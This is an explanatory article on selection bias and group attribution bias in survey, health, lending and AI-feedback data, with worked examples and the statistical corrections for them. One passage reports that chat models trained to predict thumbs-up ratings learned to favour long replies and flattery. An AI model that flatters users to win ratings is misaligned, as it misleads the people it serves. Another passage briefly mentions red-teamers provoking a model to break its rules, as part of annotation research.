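The total was almost right because overcounts of some groups offset undercounts of others. The census contained about 95 records for every 100 Hispanic people and nearly 102 for every 100 non-Hispanic white people. The inclusion rate for Hispanic people was therefore about 6.5% lower. This difference would carry over to a model trained on census data and to any survey that used the census as its benchmark.

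The U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Coverage Estimates From the Post-Enumeration Survey* (2022) also reports statistically significant undercounts in six states and overcounts in eight. The estimated undercount was 5.04% in Arkansas and 3.48% in Florida, although the Arkansas estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.40% to 8.68%.

The U.S. Census Bureau uses "coverage error" for everyone the census missed, counted twice or included by mistake, which is broader than a gap in the sampling frame. A household that was on the address list but never answered might also go uncounted, and a survey researcher would call that non-response. The Post-Enumeration Survey measures the size of an undercount but does not show at which step people were missed.

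The benchmark also has gaps, because the Post-Enumeration Survey leaves out people in student dormitories, nursing homes and remote parts of Alaska. The bureau made a second estimate, based mainly on birth, death and other official records, and found an undercount of 5.4% for children under 5, almost twice the survey's figure.

### Non-response in a health study

UK Biobank, a health study that many researchers use to build models of disease risk, shows how much non-response can matter. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited about 9.2 million people registered with the National Health Service and living within 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres. Only about 502,000 people, or 5.5%, joined.

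In *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, Li, Dite and colleagues (2025) followed 466,163 of these participants who had no history of cancer when they joined. Over a median of 12 years, 47,535 of them developed cancer, 10% fewer than the 52,840 expected from national rates for people of the same age, sex and year of birth.

The main reason is probably that healthier people volunteer more often. UK Biobank participants smoke and drink less than the general population and are less often obese. The shortfall was larger among women (15%) than among men (5%), and larger in the least deprived quarter of participants (13%) than in the most deprived (3%). Part of the shortfall may come from leaving out everyone who had already had cancer, which made the group healthier from the start.

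The bias can run in either direction. Lung cancer was more than 30% rarer among UK Biobank participants than in the general population, but prostate cancer was 20% more common. Li and colleagues suggest that health-conscious men more often ask for a prostate test, which finds cancers that would otherwise go unnoticed. A model that learned absolute risks from UK Biobank could therefore underestimate the general population's risk of lung cancer and overestimate its risk of prostate cancer.

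Comparisons between participants may be safer. Li and colleagues argue that a study of this size can still correctly estimate how much a risk factor raises the chance of cancer, even if the absolute risks are wrong. But *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability* reports that when researchers weighted the participants to resemble the people UK Biobank had meant to study, nearly all the associations they tested changed, and some reversed direction. Those associations were between pairs of demographic characteristics, not between a risk factor and cancer, so they do not refute Li and colleagues. They do show that non-response can distort comparisons within a dataset.

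### Who clicks thumbs up

Chatbot companies also depend on volunteers when they ask users to rate answers with a thumbs up or down. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. For chatbots generally, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users give such ratings.

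A low response rate is not itself a bias, but there is evidence that users rate some kinds of reply less often than others. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chat models already in public use, found that users often skip the rating when a model asks a clarifying question and rate only the final, concrete answer. Models that learned to predict thumbs-up clicks therefore favoured long replies over clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the ratings encouraged flattery. Because the missing ratings are concentrated in particular kinds of reply, a company could have this problem even if every user rated something.

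*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses ratings of Anthropic's Claude. It warns that users may be more likely to rate very good and very bad conversations, so it advises against comparing rates in the rated conversations with those in ordinary traffic.

One way to learn about users who do not click a rating is to read what they write next. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each developer's following message. It found satisfaction or frustration in about 8% of turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times as many as the developers had rated. Its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of the messages they checked.

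### Who votes in chatbot arenas

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a widely cited ranking of models. Nobody draws the voters at random from the people who use chatbots, so the ranking is open to sampling bias. It can also suffer from coverage bias, because many chatbot users have never heard of the site, and from non-response bias, because not every visitor chooses to vote, as *Search Arena* (2025) notes of a similar project.

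Language is one visible gap, with French making up only 1.5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, an open dataset from the same organisation. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena that the French government opened in 2024. By February 2026 the arena had collected more than 250,000 votes, and 89% of its data was in French.

The French arena fills a gap in coverage, but its voters are still volunteers. Schools and universities use it widely, which may be why about 32% of its prompts concern science, technology or education. A national digital-skills programme is expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026, which could make the voters even less typical of the French public. Termignon and colleagues therefore call their ranking indicative rather than definitive.

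A language model's ranking can depend on who votes. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, with targets for age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once, for at least three turns, and then chose between them. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

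These results suggest that an arena with mostly young voters would produce a different ranking from one with older voters. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruited raters are better than volunteers. Prolific's participants also signed up for paid online studies, and balancing them by age does not remove their other differences from people who would never sign up.

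A change in ratings over time does not prove that the pool of voters has changed. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among voters they could follow over time, it rose by 1.9 points a month, so new voters cannot explain all of the change. However, they identified voters by network address, which several people may share. The stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change in 2024, so the drift affected judgements of quality much more than the ranking.

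### When the people who label data are not typical

The ratings used to train chatbots often come from a much smaller group than an arena's voters. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many datasets of human preferences rely on a very small pool of annotators, sometimes employees of the company that builds the model.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated how an unbalanced pool of annotators affects a model that detects offensive tweets. In their simulated population, half the people find tweets offensive more readily than the other half. They trained models on labels from balanced pools and from pools in which the more tolerant group supplied two thirds or three quarters of the labels.

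The unbalanced pools barely changed the models' F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, but they moved the models' probabilities further from the share of people who would find a tweet offensive. This error grew as the two groups disagreed more. Someone who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the bias. The size of the effect in practice is uncertain because Eckman and colleagues chose how strongly the two groups disagreed.

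Even a representative group of raters cannot make up for a poor selection of answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers that expressed different values. A grieving person, for example, might prefer a religious answer or a secular one. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

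Developers usually ask raters to choose from up to four answers that a model has generated independently. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, these sets of four included an answer with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. The independently generated answers therefore have a coverage problem that recruiting more raters would not fix, because raters can choose only from the answers they are shown.

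## How to measure and correct selection bias

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove selection bias, and it can make a wrong figure look more certain. In the product survey with uneven refusals, 340 replies gave an estimate of 73% when the true figure was 56%. Inviting all 10,000 owners instead of 1,000 would bring 3,400 replies and cut the margin of error from 4.7 percentage points to 1.5, but the estimate would still be 73%.

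### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of an average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average in the data minus the average in the population. Here f is the share of the population included in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much the outcome varies across the population. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between being included and the outcome across the population. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be included, and zero if the people included have the same average as everyone else.

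To derive the formula, let R be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be the outcome. The average in the data equals the population average of R·Y divided by f. Subtracting the population average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f). The result holds exactly for any dataset, randomly sampled or not, provided the recorded outcomes are correct.

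For the 340 replies, f is 0.034, so the middle factor is 5.33. With 56% of owners planning to buy A, σ is √(0.56 × 0.44), or 0.496. The error is 0.169, so ρ must be 0.169 / (5.33 × 0.496), or about 0.064. A correlation this small, which many researchers would dismiss, produces an error of 17 percentage points here.

Meng also converts the correlation into an effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample with the same expected squared error:

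n_eff ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

For the survey this gives about 8.6, so an estimate from the 340 replies is about as accurate as one from nine random replies. The same would be true of the 3,400 replies, because their error is the same.

Random sampling works well because it keeps the correlation ρ close to 1/√N, where N is the size of the population. For the 231 million people eligible to vote in the United States in 2016, that is about 0.00007. When people choose whether to answer, nothing keeps ρ that small. Using a large survey from that election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, meaning that Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely to report their preference. At that correlation, replies from 2.3 million voters would give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

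Nobody can calculate ρ from the dataset alone, since R is 1 for everyone in it. The calculation needs the true population average, and a researcher who already knows that average seldom needs the survey. Calculating ρ is most useful for learning how far to trust a collection method on other questions.

### Three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination

This calculation is rarely possible, but it was for COVID-19 vaccination in the US, where health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the count of adults who had received a first dose.

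| Survey | Replies | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the estimate from a week of Delphi-Facebook responses was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. By May, the Household Pulse's effective sample size was more than 99% smaller than its nominal one. The 95% confidence intervals of the small Axios-Ipsos survey contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those of the Delphi-Facebook survey were too narrow to see on a chart and far from that figure.

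The surveys recruited people differently. Delphi-Facebook invited active Facebook users. The Household Pulse drew households at random, but only from the 81% of its address list for which the Census Bureau had a mobile number or email address. Axios-Ipsos used a panel that had recruited its members by post and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. When Bradley and colleagues removed the 21 people in this offline group from one wave, the estimated vaccination rate rose by half a percentage point, moving further from the true rate.

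Both large surveys failed to track changes accurately, which people who use biased surveys sometimes argue they can still do. The errors grew from a few points in January, and both surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was spreading. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects that Meng's correlation does not account for other kinds of survey error and cannot settle whether a survey is suitable for following trends. The objection is fair as a general point, because Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, so misunderstood questions would also have affected it. But they also compared the trends directly with the official count, and that comparison does not depend on what caused the errors.

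Small surveys can be badly wrong too. Bradley and colleagues examined three more small or medium-sized surveys, and two of them missed the official figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with about 25,000 replies was off by 37 points on average, and one with about 2,700 was off by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points.

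### Inverse-probability weighting

If some groups are less likely to be in the data, a researcher can give their members more weight. In inverse-probability weighting, each person's weight is 1 divided by the inclusion rate of people like them. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives the example of four similar women in a medical study, three of whom drop out. The fourth had a one-in-four chance of staying, so she receives a weight of 4 and represents all four women.

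The method repairs the product survey with uneven refusals:

| | Owners | Replies | Inclusion rate | Weight | Plan to buy A | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A owners | 6,000 | 300 | 5% | 20 | 240 | 4,800 |
| B owners | 4,000 | 40 | 1% | 100 | 8 | 800 |

The weighted total is 5,600 out of 10,000 owners, or 56%, which is the true figure.

The email survey still gives 66% after weighting, because the people who replied quickly were unusually keen on A. Weighting can't correct the survey of A owners alone, because it has no answers from B owners to weight.

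Weighting therefore works under two conditions. Every group must have an inclusion rate above zero, and the researcher must have measured every factor that affects inclusion and is related to the outcome. Within each group, the people in the data then have the same outcomes, on average, as those left out. A researcher can look for empty groups by comparing the data with a population list. But as Hernán and colleagues point out, nobody can confirm from the data that every relevant factor was measured.

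*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-attack prediction, shows that weighting can fail completely. In one simulation, a patient's chance of being tested depended on a recorded measurement and a second factor unavailable to the model. This selection reversed the model's ranking of patients by risk. Weights calculated from the recorded measurement made no difference, but weights calculated from the true testing probabilities raised the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, to 0.638. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

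The vaccination surveys show a milder failure. After weighting, the Household Pulse matched the US population in education and race, yet in late May it still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues suspect political allegiance and rural residence, which its weights did not cover. To test how much the weights mattered, they also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to approximate Delphi-Facebook's cruder scheme. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook in the same period, so most of the difference must have come from how the surveys recruited respondents.

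Weighting also reduces precision, because the result depends more on a few people with large weights. A standard formula for the effective sample size after weighting is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. For the 340 replies, it gives 192. Unlike Meng's effective sample size, this figure does not account for any remaining bias.

Weighted estimates become very unstable when an inclusion rate is close to zero. If only one B owner had replied, that person would have a weight of 4,000, and their answer alone would decide whether the estimate was 48% or 88%. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in shop data, where companies track niche products far less often than popular ones. One alternative it reviews, overlap weighting, concentrates on the part of the population with a reasonable chance of inclusion. The results are steadier but no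 longer describe the whole population.

### Heckman's model

When unmeasured factors affect both the outcome and who is included in the sample, a researcher can try to model the selection itself. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats the bias as the effect of a variable missing from a regression and applies this approach to women's work. Wages are recorded only for women who have jobs, so if women who could earn little tend to stay at home, the recorded wages overstate what women without jobs would earn.

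In outline, the model has two equations:

outcome: y = xβ + u

inclusion: a person is in the data if zγ + v > 0

Here x and z are measured characteristics, β and γ are their effects, and u and v stand for everything unmeasured. If u and v are correlated, u no longer averages zero among the people in the data. Assuming that both follow a normal distribution and that v has variance 1, the average outcome among those people is

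xβ + c · λ(zγ)

where c is the covariance of u and v, and λ is the normal density divided by the cumulative normal probability. An ordinary regression omits the last term, which is why its estimates are biased.

To make the correction, the researcher first estimates each person's chance of inclusion, using both the people in the sample and those left out, and calculates λ from it, then adds λ to the regression as a variable. For someone with a 90% chance of inclusion, λ is about 0.2, and for someone with a 50% chance it is about 0.8, so the correction is larger for people who were less likely to be included.

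This correction requires some information about the people left out, and the result depends on the assumed normal distribution. In practice it also requires a variable that affects inclusion but not the outcome. Having small children might serve for women's wages, if one accepts that it changes whether a woman works but not what she could earn. Without such a variable, λ depends on the same characteristics as the rest of the regression, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

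### Selective labels

A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. Its example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if a judge releases them.

Selective labels can break either condition for weighting. If a bank rejects everyone below a certain score, the inclusion rate below that score is zero. If loan officers use their own judgement, approval may depend on impressions that nobody wrote down.

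*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans approved in the normal way.

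Kozodoi and colleagues used loans granted at random to check how accurately other tests measured a new model's AUC. A test on normally approved loans misjudged it by about 0.12, and weighting the test data did no better (0.13). They then added the rejected applicants to the test, drew each one's unknown outcome many times using an estimated chance of default, and averaged the results. This reduced the error to 0.01.

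Correcting the training data helped much less. A model trained on approved loans alone had an AUC of 0.798 on the random loans. Weighting raised it to 0.804 and a two-step Heckman model to 0.803. The best method, which gave likely labels to some rejected applicants, reached 0.817. Treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered the AUC to 0.668. In simulations, Heckman's model did best when staff overruled more than a fifth of the automatic decisions for reasons missing from the data, which is the situation it was designed for.

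A lender that hasn't granted any loans at random can still work out a range for a model's default rate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that a model is easy to check where it is stricter than the loan officers, because the records show whether those borrowers repaid. There are no such records where the model is more lenient. Suppose a model would approve 50 applicants, and officers approved 40 of them, of whom 4 defaulted. The other 10 might all repay or all default, so the default rate under the model would be between 8% (4 in 50) and 28% (14 in 50). The range widens as the model approves more of the applicants the officers rejected.

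Retraining can make selection bias permanent. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that decide whose outcomes enter the next round of data. If such a model wrongly rejects a type of applicant who would have repaid, the next dataset contains no repayments from those applicants to correct the error.

### Selection on a common effect

Selection can also create a connection between two things that are unrelated in the population when both affect who gets into the data. Hernán and colleagues illustrate this with a genetic variant and smoking, which both cause heart disease. In the following invented figures, half of 1,000 people have the variant, and half of each group smoke.

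| | People | Risk of heart disease | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| Variant only | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Smoking only | 250 | 40% | 100 |
| Both | 250 | 60% | 150 |

Suppose a researcher studying a genetic variant that can cause heart disease collects data only from heart patients. Of the 250 patients with the variant, 150 smoke (60%), compared with 100 of the 110 without it (91%). The variant seems to go with less smoking, although it has no effect on smoking. Patients without the variant usually have heart disease for some other reason, which in this example is nearly always smoking.

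A model trained on these patients would learn a pattern that holds only among heart patients, so the harm depends on where people use the model. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the risk in the table would restore every row to 250 people, but a researcher who has seen only heart patients does not know those risks.

Early COVID-19 data had this structure. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, severe cases and health workers were overrepresented among the people tested, because health workers were often tested for their jobs. Among those tested, health workers were therefore less likely to be severely ill, which made their work look protective. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, warn of the same bias in data from hospital patients and volunteers. A "collider" is a common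 effect.

Hernán and colleagues reserve the term "selection bias" for this mechanism to distinguish it from confounding, where two variables are associated because they share a cause. Google's broader definition covers any unrepresentative choice of examples.

### What each check can show

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the make-up of the data with official figures | Which groups are too large or too small | Whether people in the data differ from others in the same group |
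| Calculate an inclusion rate for each group | Groups with a rate of zero, which weighting cannot restore | Gaps in characteristics that nobody recorded |
| Compare an outcome with an outside benchmark and calculate ρ | The size of the error for that outcome | Errors in other outcomes or in the benchmark |
| Repeat the weighting with different variables | How far the estimate depends on that choice | Factors missing from every version |
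| Look at the largest weights and the sample size left after weighting | Whether a few cases decide the result | Any remaining bias |
| Fill in unknown outcomes with the best and worst cases | A range for the true figure | Where in the range it lies |
| Accept or label a small random share of cases | How the model performs on the whole target population | Chance error, if the share is very small |

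The random share is the only check in the table that deals with unmeasured causes of selection without extra assumptions. It can be expensive, as about 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad, and random decisions may be unacceptable in bail or medicine. D'Amour describes a compromise by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) in which people still make every decision, but chance determines whether they see the AI system's advice. This measures exactly how much the advice changes the quality of their decisions. It also gives a range for how well the system would perform alone, which is narrower than the range from comparing the system with only one of the two groups of decision-makers.

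### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers of medical models have few practical ways to check for selection bias before release, according to *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026). Existing methods require either full data on the target population or complete knowledge of why people entered the dataset. The paper gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which was trained on data from three healthcare systems, used across the United States and later criticized for performing poorly outside those systems.

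One method estimates an upper limit on a model's average error in the target population. It needs individual records from that population for only a few causes of selection, such as income and education, plus averages and variances for other possible causes, such as disability. It weights the training cases by the causes with individual records, then assumes the least favourable values for the rest. In tests on synthetic data and two collections of medical records, the limit was close to the true error. The method assumes that every kind of patient appears in the training data and that the list of causes is complete.

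Economists have reached a similar position on selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives a range of possible answers for cases where a judge may have seen something the records lack. It derives exact answers only where the records explain the selection and every kind of case had some chance of inclusion. Researchers also haven't settled on how to treat the missing outcomes in training. Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compare five approaches on Pennsylvania court data in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*.

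Selection bias also affects tests of language models. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines the practice of testing faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer, only on questions the model answered correctly. The faithfulness score was 50.7% across all questions but about 58% on those answered correctly. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps, a measure of difficulty, lowered the second figure only to 56.4%. Testers can easily correct this bias by scoring the wrong answers too, since they already have them.

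## How to check for group attribution bias

Group attribution bias combines three effects that social psychologists study separately: generalising from a member to the group or from the group to a member, favouring one's own group, and seeing members of other groups as alike. A check that finds one can miss the other two.

### Generalising from a member or a decision

In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett had people read a vivid magazine article about a woman who had spent many years on welfare and managed her life badly. They told some readers that recipients of her age stayed on welfare for 15 years on average, which made her look typical, and told others that the average was two years, which made her look like a rare exception. Both groups then judged welfare recipients in general more harshly than people who had not read the article, and the statistics made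 little difference. In a second experiment, people watched a filmed interview with a supposed prison guard who came across as either humane or brutal. They generalised to other guards even when told that this one was unusual.

Allison and Messick's *The Group Attribution Error* (1985) reports that people tended to assume a group's members agreed with its decision, even when the way the group had reached it was poor evidence of what they thought. Suppose a town requires a two-thirds majority to build a swimming pool, and 60% of residents vote for it. The proposal fails, but anyone who concludes that the residents don't want a pool is wrong about most of them. A dataset builder makes the same mistake by recording a union's official position as the opinion of every member.

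### Favouring one's own group

Tajfel's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) tested how little it takes for people to favour their own group. In one experiment, 48 schoolboys in Bristol said which of two sets of abstract paintings they preferred. Tajfel told them he had used their preferences to sort them into a Klee group and a Kandinsky group, but he assigned them at random. Each boy then divided points worth small sums of money between two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group.

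The boys chose from fixed pairs of payments. One set ranged from 7 points for a boy in the chooser's own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. The boys tended to choose towards the first end, which put their own group ahead, even though the boy in that group could get up to 12 points fewer as a result. They also considered fairness, and many choices fell between that end and the equal split.

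These boys were not generalising, because they knew nothing about any member of either group. In-group bias therefore doesn't fit the crash course's definition of group attribution bias, which is generalising from individuals to their group. Favouritism and generalisation can also occur separately. A manager may favour a fellow graduate for a job while admitting that other applicants are better, without generalising about anyone. Another manager may meet two brilliant graduates of a rival university and conclude that everyone from there is brilliant, which is a generalisation but doesn't favour the manager's own group.

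Google's example of in-group bias is two people building a résumé-screening model who believe that applicants from the computer-science academy they attended are better qualified. That is a belief about a group, perhaps generalised from themselves, so it fits the definition of group attribution bias better than that of in-group bias. Google's glossary also defines an in-group as the people one interacts with regularly. By that definition, the boys in Tajfel's experiments had no in-group, because they did not know who else was in their group.

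### Seeing other groups as uniform

Quattrone and Jones, in *The Perception of Variability Within In-Groups and Out-Groups* (1980), showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a film of a young man making a small choice, such as whether to wait alone or with other people. The film introduced him as being from one of the two universities. The students then estimated how many others at his university would choose the same. They generalised more from his choice when he came from the other university, mainly when they had no firm expectations beforehand.

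The homogeneity effect is linked to the definition of group attribution bias because a person who sees a group's members as alike has a reason to generalise from one member to the rest.

Park and Rothbart measured the effect more directly in *Perception of Out-Group Homogeneity and Levels of Social Categorization* (1982). They asked 90 members of three sororities how similar the women in each sorority were to one another. Members saw more variety in their own sorority than outsiders did. In another experiment, men and women estimated how many people of each sex would agree with various statements, and each sex expected the other to give more stereotypical answers.

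The effect sometimes reverses, and psychologists disagree about why. Simon and Brown (1987) found in *Perceived Intragroup Homogeneity in Minority-Majority Contexts* that people in the smaller of two groups saw their own group as more uniform. Other psychologists attribute the reversal to status, arguing that people tend to see low-status groups as uniform whether or not they belong to them. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) review studies in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* in which members of dominant groups saw outsiders as more alike, while members of subordinate groups saw themselves as more alike.

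Group size and status often go together, but neither explains all the results. Simon and Brown used arbitrary groups with virtually no status, while the status studies include women among the subordinate groups even though women are not a minority. The dispute matters for data collection because a common remedy is to ask people to describe their own group. If the reversal is real, members of a small or low-status group may also make their group look too uniform when they describe it.

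### The résumé example in numbers

Google's example of out-group homogeneity bias uses the same résumé model. Its builders believe that all applicants who did not attend a computer-science academy lack the expertise for the job. Suppose they label 100 such applicants, 40 of whom are qualified, and mark them all as unqualified. Although 60% of the labels are correct, a model trained on them learns to reject everyone in this group, including the 40 qualified applicants.

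If the builders also label 100 applicants from their own academy without a mistake, 160 of the 200 labels are correct, or 80%, which may look acceptable for a difficult judgement. The model's test results would look even better, because builders normally measure accuracy on labelled examples they have set aside, and those examples contain the same error. A model that rejects every outsider would agree with all the outsiders' test labels and score 100% on them.

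Favouritism and the homogeneity effect produce different patterns in raters' scores. In the invented example below, four applicants from outside the raters' group deserve scores from 3 to 9, and applicants need 7 to pass.

| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Number who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved scores | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Raters take 2 points off every outsider | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
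| Raters see all outsiders as average | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing average scores would catch the raters who take two points off outsiders' scores. It would miss the raters who see all outsiders as average, even though they reject more people. Adding two points to every outsider's score would fully correct the second row, but nothing can correct the third, because its scores no longer contain any information about which outsiders are better.

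### Crossing annotators' groups with subjects' groups

Both effects enter a dataset through the choice of who describes or labels whom. Google warns that raters who are the developers' friends, family or colleagues can invalidate a product test or a dataset. In its example for descriptions, the Lilliputians from *Gulliver's Travels* describe the windows, doors and styles of one another's houses in detail, but say that Brobdingnagians all live in identical houses. A model trained on these descriptions could not learn that Brobdingnagian houses differ.

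To check for favouritism in labels, an investigator can have annotators from each group judge the same examples from each group, and compare the results:

| | Academy applicants passed | Other applicants passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy raters | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Other raters | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The relevant number is the difference between the two gaps, here 20 points. If academy applicants were stronger, both gaps would grow by the same amount. If one set of raters were stricter with everybody, both figures in its row would fall but its gap would stay the same. A difference between the gaps means the raters' group affects how they treat the two kinds of applicant.

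Academy raters may favour academy applicants, other raters may favour the other applicants, or both, and the table can't show which. Finding out requires a benchmark, such as a work test marked by people who do not know where anyone studied. If 50% of academy applicants and 40% of the others passed such a test, the academy raters would be 10 percentage points too generous to academy applicants and 10 points too harsh on the others.

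Most real data of this kind come from labels for toxic language. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 labels from 828 Americans on 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Jewish people. For each post, three members of the relevant group and three outsiders judged whether it would be toxic to that group. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

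Some of that disagreement must be noise, since two sets of three people from the same group would also disagree sometimes. Agreement among annotators was only moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.30 and 0.47. But noise does not explain why outsiders consistently gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people, and lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

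*STAR* (2024) found that annotators were more likely to see hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes as a violation when their own group was the target. People tried to provoke a language model into breaking its rules, and annotators then judged the conversations. When the rules concerned hate speech or stereotypes, annotators from the targeted group saw a violation in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for other annotators. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) compared many more combinations of annotator and target. It found that people had a mild tendency to report more hate against their own group than others did, though not in every group.

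These studies used different material and asked different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict, but their results show that the direction of a gap between annotators' groups can't be assumed in advance. Such a gap may also come from knowledge rather than favouritism, because members may know things that outsiders don't, such as which insults their community has reclaimed as friendly words. Suvarna and colleagues treat members' labels as correct, which is reasonable when the question is what would be toxic to those members. Existing toxicity detectors matched these labels 63.6% of the time on average. Treating members' labels as correct would make less sense for résumés, because belonging to the academy doesn't make a rater a better judge of who can program.

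Annotators' generalisations about a group can affect their labels even when their own group membership is not a factor. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021), annotators rated the competence of various social groups from 1 to 8. Each additional point was associated with 3.0% more hate speech labels on texts mentioning that group. Annotators were apparently more likely to notice hatred of people they considered capable. An investigator can check for this bias by asking annotators about their views of each group and comparing the answers with their labels.

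Measuring annotator agreement separately within each group also helps. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) did this for emotion labels on texts in African American Vernacular English, comparing pairs of annotators from inside the community, pairs from outside it, and mixed pairs. If mixed pairs agree much less often than the others, the groups are reading the texts differently. If agreement is about equally low for all pairs, the task itself may be unclear.

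### Comparing the variety of descriptions

The homogeneity effect needs a measure of spread. For numerical ratings, the standard deviation will do. For categories, psychologists have used the probability of differentiation, the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group differ in some attribute:

PD = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of the group in category i. Suppose Lilliputians describe the occupations of ten other Lilliputians as four farmers, three bakers, two tailors and a judge. The probability of differentiation is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.70. If they describe ten Brobdingnagians as eight farmers and two soldiers, it is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32.

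The lower figure alone is not evidence of bias, since most Brobdingnagians may really be farmers. The investigator has to compare the figure with a census of occupations, or at least with what Brobdingnagians report about themselves.

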